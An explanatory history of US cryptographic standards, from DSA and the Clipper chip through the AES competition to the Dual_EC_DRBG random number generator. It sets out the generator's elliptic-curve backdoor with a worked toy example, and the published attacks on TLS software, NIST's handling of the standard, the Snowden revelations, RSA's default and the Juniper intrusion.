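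A simple defence is to generate the prime from a random seed by a fixed public procedure and publish the seed, so that anyone can repeat the calculation. The designer then can't start from a convenient polynomial. The 1994 standard described such a procedure but made publishing the seed optional, and most people didn't publish it.

This turned out to matter less for DSA than for Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which two computers use to agree on a key and which also relies on discrete logarithms. In a 2016 scan of servers that used DSA keys for remote logins, nearly all had their own primes. Shared primes were much more common in Diffie–Hellman. In September 2016 more than 900,000 web servers were choosing primes from a set that came from NIST's test data. Those primes may be sound, but users cannot check, because neither NIST nor the internet standard that adopted them published the seeds.

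### The Clipper chip

DSA kept encryption out of the signature standard, but people still needed it, and DES was getting old. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip as a replacement for use on telephone lines. The chip would strongly encrypt calls, faxes and data while leaving the police a way to listen in.

The method was called key escrow. The manufacturer gave each chip its own key and split a copy into two parts. NIST kept one part and an office of the Treasury Department kept the other. Whenever two Clipper phones encrypted a call, they also sent a short block of data, the Law Enforcement Access Field, which identified the chip. Police with authority for a wiretap could read the identifier and ask both agencies for their parts of the key. They could then combine the parts and use them to recover the key for that call. NIST first estimated that the system would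 cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

The administration argued that it was acting before criminals had good encryption. James Kallstrom of the FBI told Congress that court-approved surveillance had led to more than 22,000 convictions in ten years. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning thought it would be irresponsible for the government to promote a cipher that shut out the police when it had one that didn't shut them out. Whitfield Diffie replied that the government could wait. If strong encryption proved disastrous, he said, Congress could regulate it just as easily in ten years, but a bureaucracy with built-in surveillance powers would be hard to get rid of.

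The NSA had designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, in the 1980s and kept it secret. With DES, the government had published the cipher and withheld only the reasons for its design. One official reason for keeping Skipjack secret was that anyone who had the algorithm could build a compatible product without the police access. Manufacturers therefore got Skipjack only inside tamper-resistant chips.

To reassure people, the administration invited outside experts to examine Skipjack and report publicly on its strength. Five accepted, including Denning and Walter Tuchman, who had led IBM's work on DES. They could study the classified design and the NSA's evaluation of it, but they had only a few weeks and relied heavily on the NSA's earlier work. In their interim report, in July 1993, they found no significant risk that anyone would break Skipjack by a shortcut, and they did not expect brute force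 to be a danger for 30 to 40 years. The second conclusion is easy to check. Skipjack's 80-bit key is 24 bits longer than DES's, so a search takes 2²⁴ times as much work. If the price of computing power halves every 18 months, it would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years for the cost of a Skipjack search to fall to that of a DES search in 1993.

Outsiders had to take the first conclusion on trust. The reviewers were reputable and nobody has shown that they were wrong, but five people could not examine a cipher in a few weeks as thoroughly as a whole research field could in several years. Their report was also about the cipher, while the first serious problem was in the escrow mechanism. In 1994 Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found that users, including the people the police most wanted to hear, could trick the system so that a call had Skipjack's full protection but the government could not recover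 the key.

NIST received 320 comments on the proposed standard, and only two supported it. According to NIST (1994), 213 individuals and 19 industry organisations were among those who complained that the details of the escrow system had not been available when the standard was proposed. A member of NIST's own advisory board called the notice "content-free". NIST approved the standard anyway in February 1994.

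OTA concluded that DSA and Clipper were parts of one long-term strategy to slow the spread of encryption that the government could not break. DSA would meet the demand for signatures without providing encryption, and Clipper would provide encryption that the government could decrypt. Kammer came close to confirming this when he told Congress that government standards "should not harm law enforcement/national security". Clipper was voluntary, but the government hoped that large federal orders would make it cheap and common enough to displace its rivals. An assistant attorney general expected that many criminals would use it because it would be convenient.

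Hardly anyone bought the Clipper chip. AT&T sold a Clipper telephone for about $1,100 and another version with a cipher of its own for about the same price. The Justice Department ordered 9,000 Clipper phones, but companies had already invested in DES and RSA. By 1994 a trade association had counted 245 American products that used DES, and the Federal Reserve stayed with it. Foreign businesses had little reason to buy a secret American cipher when two US agencies held the keys. In July 1994 Vice President Al Gore said that the administration would consider other forms of key escrow for computer networks, including some with published ciphers. The government declassified Skipjack in 1998.

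The two standards damaged NIST's reputation more than it deserved. NIST appeared to outsiders to have ignored industry on digital signatures and nearly everyone on Clipper. Few people knew that its own staff had argued unsuccessfully for RSA.

### The Advanced Encryption Standard

When NIST set out to replace DES in 1997, it was not sure it had enough expertise to lead the work. By then there were good cryptographers in universities and companies across North America, Europe and Asia, and NIST needed their help even though it had annoyed them. Foreign users wouldn't trust the new cipher if these cryptographers didn't.

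NIST first asked the public how it should choose a cipher, and it settled the criteria only after a workshop. Most academics stayed away from it, so NIST arranged later workshops alongside conferences they already attended. In September 1997 it invited anyone in the world to submit a cipher with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. The entries had to be public, and NIST would judge them on security, cost, and practical matters such as simplicity and how well they ran on different kinds of equipment.

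NIST received fifteen complete entries, and Kostyuk and Landau count only one whose designers were all American. The teams presented them in California in August 1998, and other researchers then tried to break them. Deutsche Telekom's entry, Magenta, was broken almost immediately. Six cryptographers published an attack on it, and several of them had entered ciphers of their own. This rivalry strengthened the competition, because the people best able to find a flaw in a design often had the most to gain from doing so.

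The researchers met again in Rome in March 1999. After the first round, NIST narrowed the field to five finalists, published its reasoning and asked for more comments. Nobody found a serious flaw in any of the five, so NIST could give more weight to speed and convenience. It chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and issued it as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001.

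People worried from the start about the NSA's role in the competition. If it entered a cipher and won, many users would refuse to trust the result. If it told NIST in confidence that another entry had a flaw, NIST would have to drop a good-looking design without explaining why, repeating the trouble over the S-boxes. Neither happened. The NSA entered no cipher and only vetted the candidates for NIST, while outside researchers did the public analysis.

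The NSA also had less reason to fight by then. Foreign governments were using stronger ciphers, fibre-optic cables were harder to tap, and the agency was turning towards breaking into computers, which often makes breaking the encryption unnecessary. In September 1997, the month NIST called for designs, the working group with NIST got a new co-chair, Brian Snow, who came from the side of the NSA that protected information and replaced someone from the side that collected it.

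Even with an open competition, the NSA could have sabotaged the standard by quietly favouring a cipher vulnerable to an attack only it knew about. But this would have depended on the cipher's two Belgian designers leaving in that weakness by mistake, and on every rival team failing to notice it. In 2003 the NSA also trusted AES enough to approve it for the government's own classified information.

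Cryptographers who had suspected NIST of taking orders from the NSA had now watched its staff publish their reasons and answer criticism for several years. The cryptographers had also done much of the work themselves, so they could hardly dismiss the result as an NSA product. AES spread quickly into other standards, and NIST later estimated that it had been worth $250 billion to the American economy. Kostyuk and Landau credit the competition with making NIST the world leader in cryptographic standards.

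That reputation carried over to standards NIST made without a competition. A competition takes years and needs many teams to enter, so NIST could not hold one for every document it published. Few outsiders had time to scrutinize each new document as closely as they had AES, and after 2001 they had less reason to think they needed to. NIST published its recommendations for random number generators in 2006 without holding a competition.

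## How the Dual_EC_DRBG backdoor works

NIST's 2006 recommendations described four random number generators. Three used ordinary ciphers or hash functions (a hash function turns any input into a short, scrambled fingerprint). The fourth, the Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator (Dual_EC_DRBG), used elliptic curves. It was much slower than the others, and anyone who knew a certain secret number could predict the rest of its output from a small sample.

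### Public and secret random numbers

A web server needs several random numbers to set up a secure connection, and it sends some of them unencrypted. In TLS, it normally sends a session ID, which labels the connection, and a "server random", which makes each connection different from the last. Neither has to be secret, but the server often uses the same generator to produce the secret number from which the connection's encryption key is derived. If an eavesdropper can work out the generator's internal state from the public numbers, they can calculate the secret number and then the key.

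Signatures are even more fragile. To sign a message with DSA, the server combines its private key *x* with a fresh random number *k* and publishes two results, *R* and *S*. If *H* is the hash of the message, then

*x* = *R*⁻¹(*Sk* − *H*) mod *q*

Everything on the right-hand side is public except *k*. Anyone who can predict *k* for a single signature can compute the private key and impersonate the server from then on.

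*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) describes a generator as two calculations. One updates the internal state, and the other turns the state into output. The output calculation has to be one-way (practically impossible to reverse), or a single output would reveal the state. Both calculations in Dual_EC_DRBG are one-way, but a secret number can connect them.

### Points on an elliptic curve

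The elliptic curves in Dual_EC_DRBG consist of pairs of whole numbers (*x*, *y*) that satisfy *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b* modulo a prime, meaning that both sides leave the same remainder when divided by that prime. One example is *y*² = *x*³ + 2*x* + 2 modulo 17. The point (5, 1) lies on this curve because 5³ + 2·5 + 2 = 137, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 17, and 1² is also 1. The curve has 18 such points, plus a "point at infinity" that behaves like zero.

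A fixed rule adds any two points to give another point on the curve. On an ordinary smooth curve, one draws a line through the two points, finds the third place where it crosses the curve, and reflects that point in the horizontal axis. With remainders there is no smooth curve to draw, but the same formulas work. Adding *k* copies of a point *Q* gives *kQ*. Starting from *Q* = (5, 1), the multiples are:

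| Multiples | Points |
|---|---|
| 1*Q* and 18*Q* | (5, 1) and (5, 16) |
| 2*Q* and 17*Q* | (6, 3) and (6, 14) |
| 3*Q* and 16*Q* | (10, 6) and (10, 11) |
| 4*Q* and 15*Q* | (3, 1) and (3, 16) |
| 5*Q* and 14*Q* | (9, 16) and (9, 1) |
| 6*Q* and 13*Q* | (16, 13) and (16, 4) |
| 7*Q* and 12*Q* | (0, 6) and (0, 11) |
| 8*Q* and 11*Q* | (13, 7) and (13, 10) |
| 9*Q* and 10*Q* | (7, 6) and (7, 11) |

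The two points in each row are reflections of each other, so they have the same *x*. 19*Q* is the point at infinity, after which the multiples start again with 20*Q* = *Q*.

Multiplying a point by a large number is quick. To reach 13*Q*, a computer doubles *Q* three times to get 2*Q*, 4*Q* and 8*Q*, and then adds 8*Q* + 4*Q* + *Q*. The same method multiplies a point by a 256-bit number in a few hundred steps. Going backwards means finding *k* from *Q* and *kQ*. In this example, one can look up *k* in the table, but the smallest curve in NIST's standard has about 2²⁵⁶ points. On that curve, the best methods known in 2006 would have needed about 2¹²⁸ steps, roughly as many as a search for a 128-bit key.

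### From one output to the next state

Dual_EC_DRBG has two fixed, public points, *P* and *Q*, and a secret state *s*. In the simplified form that NIST's John Kelsey gave in a 2013 talk, it repeats two steps:

1. Output the *x*-coordinate of *sQ*.
2. Replace *s* with the *x*-coordinate of *sP*.

The published standard updates the state before producing output, but this doesn't affect the attack. An eavesdropper who sees the *x*-coordinate of *sQ* can't recover *s*, and so can't calculate *sP* in the normal way.

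Now suppose that whoever designed the generator knows a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. The designer takes the point *sQ* from the output and multiplies it by *d*:

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

The *x*-coordinate of *sP* is the generator's next state, so the designer can now run the generator just as its owner does. The designer doesn't have to reverse either one-way calculation or learn the old *s*.

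The output gives only the *x*-coordinate, which two points share, so the designer can't tell which of them is *sQ*. Either point works, because the two are reflections of each other, and multiplying both by the same number gives another pair of reflections with the same *x*-coordinate as each other.

In the small example, let *d* = 3, so that *P* = 3*Q* = (10, 6), and let the secret state be 6. The generator calculates 6*Q* = (16, 13) and outputs 16. It then calculates 6*P* = 18*Q* = (5, 16), so its new state is 5.

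An observer who knows *d* sees only the 16. Putting *x* = 16 into the equation of the curve gives *y*² = 16, so *y* is 4 or 13. The observer multiplies both possible points by 3:

- 3 × (16, 13) = (5, 16)
- 3 × (16, 4) = (5, 1)

Both have *x* = 5, which is the new state. The next output will be the *x*-coordinate of 5*Q* = (9, 16), so the observer predicts 9 before the generator produces it. The observer can then predict 10 and 0, after which this tiny generator returns to its starting state and repeats.

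### The full-size generator

The most widely used version of Dual_EC_DRBG works with 256-bit numbers on a standard curve called P-256. It discards the top 16 bits of the *x*-coordinate and outputs the other 240 bits, or 30 bytes.

An attacker who knows *d* has to guess the missing bits, which have only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible values. About half of these don't match any point on the curve, leaving around 32,768 candidates. The attacker multiplies each candidate point by *d*, works out what the generator would produce next, and compares this with a few more bytes of real output.

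Shumow and Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, announced this attack in a short talk, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, at the Crypto conference in August 2007. They did not know the *d* behind the official points, so they chose a secret number of their own, used it to make a new *Q*, and attacked the generator with that *Q* in place of the official one. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the internal state.

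The attack also takes little computation. In 2013 Aris Adamantiadis published a demonstration that took about 18.5 seconds on one processor core, according to *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2014). The paper's own code took 3.7 seconds.

Software may mix additional input, such as the current time, into the generator's state whenever it asks for random numbers, which could hinder the attacker. In the 2006 version, the generator mixed this input directly into the old *s*. The attacker knows *sP* but not *s*, so they could not calculate the new state even if they guessed the input correctly, unless the software had asked for more than 30 bytes at once. In March 2007 NIST added a step that replaces *s* with the *x*-coordinate of *sP* at the end of each request. The attacker can calculate this new state, and then has only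 the additional input left to guess.

The change was officially meant to protect earlier output if someone stole the generator's current state. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler and faster change would have done this without helping an attacker. That is suspicious, though people also design standards clumsily without meaning harm. The change mattered less in practice than it might have, because none of the attacks Checkoway and colleagues later carried out depended on it.

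### The bias in the output

Before the 2007 talk, cryptographers had found a different fault in the generator, which came from the same 16 bits. On average, 65,536 points on the curve lead to any given 240-bit output, but the number typically varies by about 256 either way. Outputs with more points behind them appear slightly more often, whereas in a truly random generator all outputs would be equally likely.

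Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, sent NIST a paper about the generator's bias in March 2006. He could predict its next bit with an advantage of 0.0011 over guessing. Two months later, Schoenmakers and Sidorenko (2006), in *Cryptanalysis of the Dual Elliptic Curve Pseudorandom Generator*, measured the bias on an ordinary PC. They generated 1.32 million blocks of output and found that an average of 65,537 points led to each one, instead of 65,536. Because of that difference, an observer who sees one block and guesses whether it came from Dual_EC_DRBG or a truly random source can be right 50.08% of the time. With 4,000 blocks and two and a half hours of computing, the observer is right about 55% of the time.

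This bias doesn't reveal anyone's key. Brown and Gjøsteen, in *A Security Analysis of the NIST SP 800-90*, argued that it was harmless when the generator made keys, but not when software used a long stream of its output to encrypt a message directly. Still, a generator's output is supposed to be indistinguishable from random bits, and a home computer could distinguish Dual_EC_DRBG's. Kelsey later conceded in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (2015) that the bias broke NIST's own requirements.

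The obvious remedy was to discard more bits. Schoenmakers and Sidorenko calculated that discarding 80 of the 256 would make their attack impractical, and Shumow and Ferguson suggested discarding about half. Either change would also have nearly closed the backdoor, because someone who knew *d* would have had to try 2⁸⁰ or 2¹²⁸ possibilities instead of 2¹⁶. The generator would have been slower, since it would have produced fewer bits at each step, but nobody could have chosen it for its speed anyway, because even with every known optimisation it was already about a hundred times slower than its rivals.

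### Attacks on real software

To read real internet traffic, an attacker must know *d* and also see enough of the generator's output, which TLS was not designed to provide. The server random contains only 28 random bytes, two fewer than a full block. Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's protective side, told a conference in May 2014 that he had challenged critics to make their own points and carry out the attack in real life, and that "no one has done it yet".

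Checkoway and colleagues had posted their results the month before. Their team, which included Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, tested three families of TLS software: RSA Security's BSAFE, Microsoft's SChannel and the free library OpenSSL. Since they didn't know the real *d*, they replaced the official *Q* in each product with one of their own. They then recorded connections as an eavesdropper would and recovered the keys.

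| Software | Longest time on a cluster of 16 processors | Average time on one quad-core processor |
|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | 2 seconds | 16 seconds |
| BSAFE for Java | 64 minutes | 11 hours |
| SChannel, using an earlier connection | 63 minutes | 10 hours |
| SChannel, using one connection only | 3 hours | 29 hours |
| OpenSSL (repaired), only the exact time unknown | 1 second | 2 seconds |
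| OpenSSL (repaired), process number also unknown | 83 minutes | 12 hours |

The times differ so much because of programming decisions with no obvious connection to security. The C version of BSAFE saved leftover random bytes for later use. As a result, its session ID and server random together formed 60 consecutive bytes of output, which always contained a complete block. The Java version did not use the generator for its session ID, so the attacker had only the 28 bytes of the server random and had to guess 32 missing bits instead of 16, which takes up to 4.3 billion guesses instead of 65,536.

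Microsoft's SChannel generated its secret key before the server random. The attacker could instead use the server random from an earlier connection or, failing that, the session ID. SChannel changed the first four bytes of each session ID before sending it, and undoing this took about 14 billion guesses. SChannel also omitted the 2007 step, apparently by mistake, but this did not protect users because SChannel supplied no additional input.

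OpenSSL was the only one of the three that did, mixing in the time to the microsecond, a counter and the program's process ID. An attacker who knew everything but the microseconds needed about a second. Each unknown bit of the counter doubled the work, so a server that had been running for a long time could be much harder to attack. But OpenSSL's official version had a bug that stopped Dual_EC_DRBG from running at all, and the team had to fix it before they could test the attack. The software had passed government certification despite the bug.

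The attacks needed only a recording of the traffic, which could be years old. Except in the harder OpenSSL cases, the electricity for each attack cost between a thousandth of a cent and a dollar. An intelligence agency with *d* could easily have afforded to attack many connections, especially those using BSAFE, the only one of the three libraries that used Dual_EC_DRBG by default.

The standard's larger versions, which used 384-bit and 521-bit curves, were safer in this respect. A server random contained only 224 bits, so the attacker would have had to guess at least 160 more. In 2008, an NSA employee co-wrote a proposal for a TLS extension called Extended Random, which would have sent enough random bytes to remove this obstacle. The extension never became part of the TLS standard.

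### What the mathematics can prove

However honestly *P* and *Q* were chosen, some number *d* satisfies *P* = *dQ*, because on these curves every point except the point at infinity is a multiple of every other such point. The backdoor depends on someone knowing *d*, which a designer can easily arrange. The designer leaves *P* unchanged, picks a secret number *e*, publishes *Q* = *eP*, and calculates *d* from *e*. In the small example, *e* is 13, because 13*P* = 39*Q* = *Q*.

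The mathematics therefore proves that whoever chose the official points could have kept a working key to the generator. Since every user of the standard points shared the same *d*, one key would work against all of them. Shumow and Ferguson claimed only that the generator's security rested on a single hard calculation and that nobody outside knew whether the designer already had the answer. One of their slides lists, under "WHAT WE ARE NOT SAYING", that NIST had put in a backdoor on purpose.

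Brown and Gjøsteen found the same weakness while trying to prove the generator secure. Their proof covers the points the generator produces before it discards any bits, and it assumes that certain elliptic curve problems are as hard as they seem. It also requires *Q* to be random. They noted that if *Q* is not random, an adversary might know *d* and could recover the state.

No calculation can show that somebody kept *d*. If a designer picks *e* at random and publishes *eP* as *Q*, every possible *Q* is equally likely, just as when the designer picks the point directly at random, so a rigged *Q* looks the same as an honest one. Even an outsider who worked out *d* could not tell whether the designer had known it. Rigged DSA primes are different because very few primes have the special form that weakens them, so finding that form in a 1,024-bit prime would be strong evidence that someone had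 rigged it.

This left room for honest doubt in 2007. The security writer Bruce Schneier advised everyone to avoid the generator, but in Wired's *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2007) he could not see why the NSA would want such a trap door: "It's public, and rather obvious." However, only the possibility of a backdoor was public. A rival intelligence service could read the same slides and still not have *d*, and the NSA could deny having it without risk that a mathematician would prove otherwise. The case that the agency kept *d* rests on other evidence, including the documents Snowden leaked in 2013.

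### Points with a published seed

The designers could easily have removed the doubt by deriving *Q* from a published seed, the same defence that works for shared DSA primes. They could have chosen any string of text as the seed, hashed it and used the result as the *x*-coordinate of *Q*. If no point had that *x*-coordinate, which happens about half the time, they could have changed the seed by a fixed rule and tried again.

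A designer who generates *Q* with a hash function can't choose the resulting point, and so doesn't know which multiple of *P* it is. Finding out would require solving the same hard problem that everyone else faces. The procedure has to cover both points, because a designer who generated only *Q* this way could still pick a secret *d* and publish *P* = *dQ*. In Dual_EC_DRBG, *P* was the curve's existing base point, so only *Q* needed an explanation, which the standard did not give.

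Publishing seeds does not prevent every kind of sabotage. According to NIST slides from 2014, the NSA generated NIST's elliptic curves from published seeds, but no one had described where the seeds came from. A designer who secretly knew how to break one curve in a million could try a million seeds and publish the one that worked. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) studies this kind of sabotage and finds that its difficulty depends on what the public will accept as a good explanation. Trying many seeds would hardly have helped with *Q*, however, because each new seed gives a new point with a new unknown *d* that is no easier to find than the last.

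NIST's specialists understood all this, at least in hindsight. In *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, Kelsey called verifiably random points the "obvious choice" for the official ones. NIST instead added an appendix that told users how to generate their own. But the standard, as quoted in Project Bullrun's *The basic back door*, advised them to keep to the official points to "avoid using potentially weak points". It also required the official points in any product that needed federal certification, so a company that wanted to sell to the US government had to use the points it had reason to distrust. As far as Kelsey knew, nobody ever generated their own.

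## How Dual_EC_DRBG became a standard and entered products

The NSA designed Dual_EC_DRBG and chose its two points, but readers of NIST's standard had no way of knowing this. The standard listed two authors, Elaine Barker and John Kelsey, both of NIST. Kelsey later explained that their NSA co-authors appeared only in the acknowledgements. Much of what is known about this history comes from emails, presentations and committee notes that NIST released in 2014, after requests under the Freedom of Information Act.

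### From a banking committee to ISO and NIST

Dual_EC_DRBG started out in a financial services standard written by X9, an industry committee accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). X9 began work on random number generation in 1998 but got little done until 2003, when Dual_EC_DRBG entered the draft. In slides from 2013, Kelsey recalled that the project eventually became mainly a US government effort. NIST and NSA staff did most of the work, with some help from the NSA's Canadian counterpart. NIST and the NSA each supplied two of the four generators that NIST later published.

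Few academics saw X9's drafts, because ANSI's documents cost money and the committee worked largely out of public view. NIST got permission to post one draft before a workshop in July 2004, but took it down afterwards. Several NSA employees attended the workshop, but Don Johnson, of the security company Entrust, presented Dual_EC_DRBG. In his slides, Johnson justified its slowness by promising "increased assurance".

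An internal NIST draft included the argument that a very cautious designer might accept a slow generator if its security depended on a single, well-studied mathematical problem. Kelsey, who was editing the draft, wrote of his own explanation in a bracketed note, "I'm really blowing smoke here", and asked for help from someone who understood the attacks. In another note he suggested "one of the NSA guys". Bernstein and colleagues, who found these notes among the released files, take them as evidence that he relied on the NSA to judge its own algorithm.

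The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had meanwhile nearly finished its own standard, without Dual_EC_DRBG. Nineteen of the 24 countries that voted on its 2003 draft approved it, and most of the 150 or so comments asked for small corrections. The United States objected to the whole document. It proposed a 153-page replacement based on X9's draft, which it admitted still needed work. The replacement included Dual_EC_DRBG with the same points that NIST later adopted. ISO accepted the American approach and published its standard in 2005, before either X9 or NIST had approved the American draft.

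NIST began its own version, SP 800-90, in 2005. It had good reasons to start again in the open, since X9 was slow and its documents were hard for academics to get and poorly suited to the government's certification programme. But NIST reused essentially the same text. Steven Lipner, a Microsoft security manager who served on an outside panel that examined the affair for NIST in 2014, thought NIST had carried over parts of the text without a complete review.

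### Who asked about the points

On 27 October 2004, Kelsey asked Johnson where *Q* came from in an email titled "Minding our Ps and Qs in Dual_EC". Johnson replied within half an hour that *Q* was, in essence, "the public key for some random private key". Anyone who had kept that private key could calculate *d*, the number needed to use the backdoor.

Johnson added that the designers could have generated *Q* in the same way as the standard starting points on other curves, but that "NSA kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. The NSA's habit of secrecy might explain why it would not describe its own method, but it hardly explains why Johnson was stopped from mentioning an alternative that any specialist could have thought of. Kelsey passed the reply on to a colleague, but wrote in 2014 that he "didn't catch why this was significant then".

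Two other members of the X9 group did understand the problem. In January 2005 Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom, a Canadian company specialising in elliptic curves, filed a provisional patent application that described the backdoor. *Certicom's patent applications regarding Dual EC key escrow* reproduces the main passages. Someone who knew how the two points were related could use a single output to find all later ones, "thereby completely compromising its security".

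Brown and Vanstone claimed both the weakness and a way to prevent it as inventions. They wrote that the secret number could serve as an escrow key for "trusted law enforcement agents", and noted that web connections begin by sending random values unencrypted. Researchers later used those values to attack TLS. A designer could instead rule out an escrow key by deriving *Q* from a hashed string of text.

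Neither man seems to have told X9. Brown later said that he had tried to make the possibility public "at first quietly: with a patent", and had expected publicity to make X9 and NIST withdraw the default points. But the patent application did not become public until 27 July 2006, a month after NIST had issued its standard.

The US government saw the application much earlier. The patent office screens applications for inventions that might affect national security, and in spring 2005 it sent this one to the Defense Department. On 2 February 2006, one day after public comments on NIST's draft were due, an NSA reviewer recommended against keeping it secret. The agency therefore had a written description of the backdoor before the standard came out, even if it had not designed the backdoor. The recommendation is weak evidence of the NSA's intentions. An agency with something to hide might have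 wanted a secrecy order, but Certicom would have learned from such an order that its discovery mattered.

According to Kelsey, X9 heard about the problem anyway in 2005, when Niels Ferguson reported the attack to the committee, two years before he and Dan Shumow announced it at the Crypto conference. The NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way", that devices already using them should be able to get government certification, and that other users could reasonably generate their own. Lipner observed that the first statement might be literally true. Such a process would keep the secret number from everyone except the NSA, which was the party people were worried about.

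### Why the warnings changed so little

NIST's staff thought a backdoor was unlikely. According to Kelsey's slides, it "didn't seem like a real threat". They knew the Defense Department was already using the algorithm and at least one company had built it into a product. NIST did not want to make existing equipment ineligible for certification.

Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer on the 2014 panel, called this argument very weak. Two computers exchanging encrypted messages must use the same cipher, but they can generate random numbers in different ways. NIST could have recommended new points with a published seed and still certified the old devices. The NSA's request was a reason to keep its points as an option, but NIST made them the default.

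As a compromise, the committee added an appendix on generating other points. But the June 2004 draft already contained a rule that only products using the official points could be certified, and nobody changed it when the appendix was added. The government's testing instructions also covered only the official points. The contradiction between the appendix and the rule may therefore have been an oversight.

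NIST's public consultation did not help much. The agency published its draft on 16 December 2005 and allowed six and a half weeks for comments, including the Christmas holidays. Gjøsteen's paper on the bias in the generator's output arrived in March, after the deadline. But NIST acted on two other late comments, one from a Pitney Bowes employee that came two days late and one from Johnson that came two months late. It was still editing the document in May, so it had time to deal with the bias. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist on the 2014 panel, found that NIST chose not to because the NSA said no fix was needed. NIST issued SP 800-90 in June 2006 with the bias intact.

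After Shumow and Ferguson's talk in August 2007, NIST had another chance to withdraw the algorithm. It told Bruce Schneier in a letter that it would not do so and that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers, even though one of its own staff had an email suggesting that *Q* had been made from a private key. Preneel thought NIST should have found out who had generated the points and told the public. X9 also kept the algorithm.

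Outside cryptographers then stopped paying attention because they assumed that nobody would use a generator that was slow, biased and possibly backdoored. Tanja Lange, in *Comments on NISTIR 7977*, admitted that she could not imagine NIST still supporting it and had "failed to check". She could have learned otherwise from the list of certified products on NIST's website. More than 50 certified cryptographic modules eventually included Dual_EC_DRBG, though many may never have switched it on.

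NIST's staff told the 2014 panel that they had asked whether they thought there was a backdoor, when they should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one. Their answer to the first question depended on how much they trusted the NSA, but they could easily have answered the second by 2005 because Ferguson had already shown that a backdoor was possible.

### What the Snowden documents showed

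On 5 September 2013 The New York Times, ProPublica and The Guardian reported on the NSA's efforts to defeat encryption, using documents from Edward Snowden. One document described a "SIGINT Enabling Project" (SIGINT means signals intelligence) that aimed, among other things, to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to "influence policies, standards and specification for commercial public key technologies". The changes were meant to let the NSA into the systems while keeping them secure as far as customers and "other adversaries" were concerned.

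These passages show that the NSA had a programme to weaken commercial encryption and that standards were among its targets. They don't mention random numbers, elliptic curves or NIST. The link to Dual_EC_DRBG came from the Times, which wrote that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the NSA had engineered a fatal weakness in a 2006 NIST standard. According to the Times, the agency had written the standard and pushed it on ISO, and privately called the effort "a challenge in finesse". Kostyuk and Landau note that the first story did not name the algorithm, which the Times identified a few days later. But the first story did say that two Microsoft cryptographers had found the weakness in 2007, which fits Shumow and Ferguson's talk.

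The evidence strongly supports the inference but does not prove it. The documents show that the NSA had a motive and an organised programme. The committee records show that it provided the points, discouraged discussion of a safer way to generate them, and resisted a repair that would have nearly closed the backdoor. Each of these has a possible innocent explanation. The agency may have wanted to protect its existing devices, and it is secretive about almost everything. But together they are much harder to explain innocently, particularly given the Times's description of the memos.

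Felten, a member of the panel, considered it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a backdoor. Lipner, another member, wrote that to his knowledge nobody had confirmed the allegations, and he saw no clear sign of deliberate sabotage in NIST's account of the history. That account was unlikely to settle the matter, because NIST's staff didn't know how the NSA had made the points. The NSA sent nobody to the panel's main meeting, and it reviewed its correspondence with NIST before the correspondence was released.

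### RSA's default

A standard helps an eavesdropper only if people use it. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC_DRBG the "preferred, or default" random number generator in BSAFE, a library of encryption code that other companies built into their products. Most programmers who use such a library never choose a generator, so the default would have reached many people who had never heard of Dual_EC_DRBG.

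RSA disputed the accusation that it had taken money to put a backdoor in its software. Matthew Green, a cryptographer who had helped to test the attacks on BSAFE, found it unclear exactly what the company was denying. In *The strange story of “Extended Random”*, he wrote that RSA could have chosen the default innocently, since Dual_EC_DRBG was a NIST standard. A company might well accept payment to support a government customer's preferred algorithm without knowing what was wrong with it. But this defends the original decision better than it defends RSA for still having Dual_EC_DRBG as BSAFE's default in 2013, six years after Wired reported the possible backdoor.

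BSAFE also offered Extended Random, the proposed addition to TLS that would have exposed more of the generator's output. According to the proposal, which had a co-author from the NSA, the Defense Department wanted longer public random values for "cryptographic parity". Bernstein and colleagues could find no definition of this phrase and no attack that the longer values would prevent. Even if a server made a billion billion connections, the chance that the existing values would repeat was less than 1 in 10³¹. Few people used the extension, and a 2012 survey of internet traffic found a request for it in about one connection in 77,000.

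Richard George, the former NSA technical director, said in his 2014 talk that the NSA had wanted to use the generator itself. He said it had assured the people writing the standard that nobody else would use it, "because it looks ugly, it's really slow", and that others could put in any parameters they wanted. NIST recalled that the Defense Department was already using the algorithm, which partly supports his account. But if the NSA expected nobody else to use the generator, it had little reason to pay a company to make it the default for its customers. As of 2015, Bernstein and colleagues knew of no public comment from the NSA on the payment, the certification rule or the instruction to Johnson.

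### The intruder at Juniper

Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, added Dual_EC_DRBG to its NetScreen firewall software in 2008. Organisations used the firewalls to link their offices through virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic crossing the public internet. Juniper used its own *Q* instead of the NSA's, so Kelsey was wrong to think that nobody had. Juniper also intended to pass the output through a second generator, which would have hidden the numbers an attacker needs.

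Around 2012 an intruder replaced the point *Q* in Juniper's code with another. Only in December 2015 did the company disclose that it had found unauthorised code in its products. The intruder could have made the new point from a secret number, as the NSA could have done years earlier, and did not need the NSA's secret or any new mathematics. The firewalls kept working normally because two devices can communicate even if their generators use different points.

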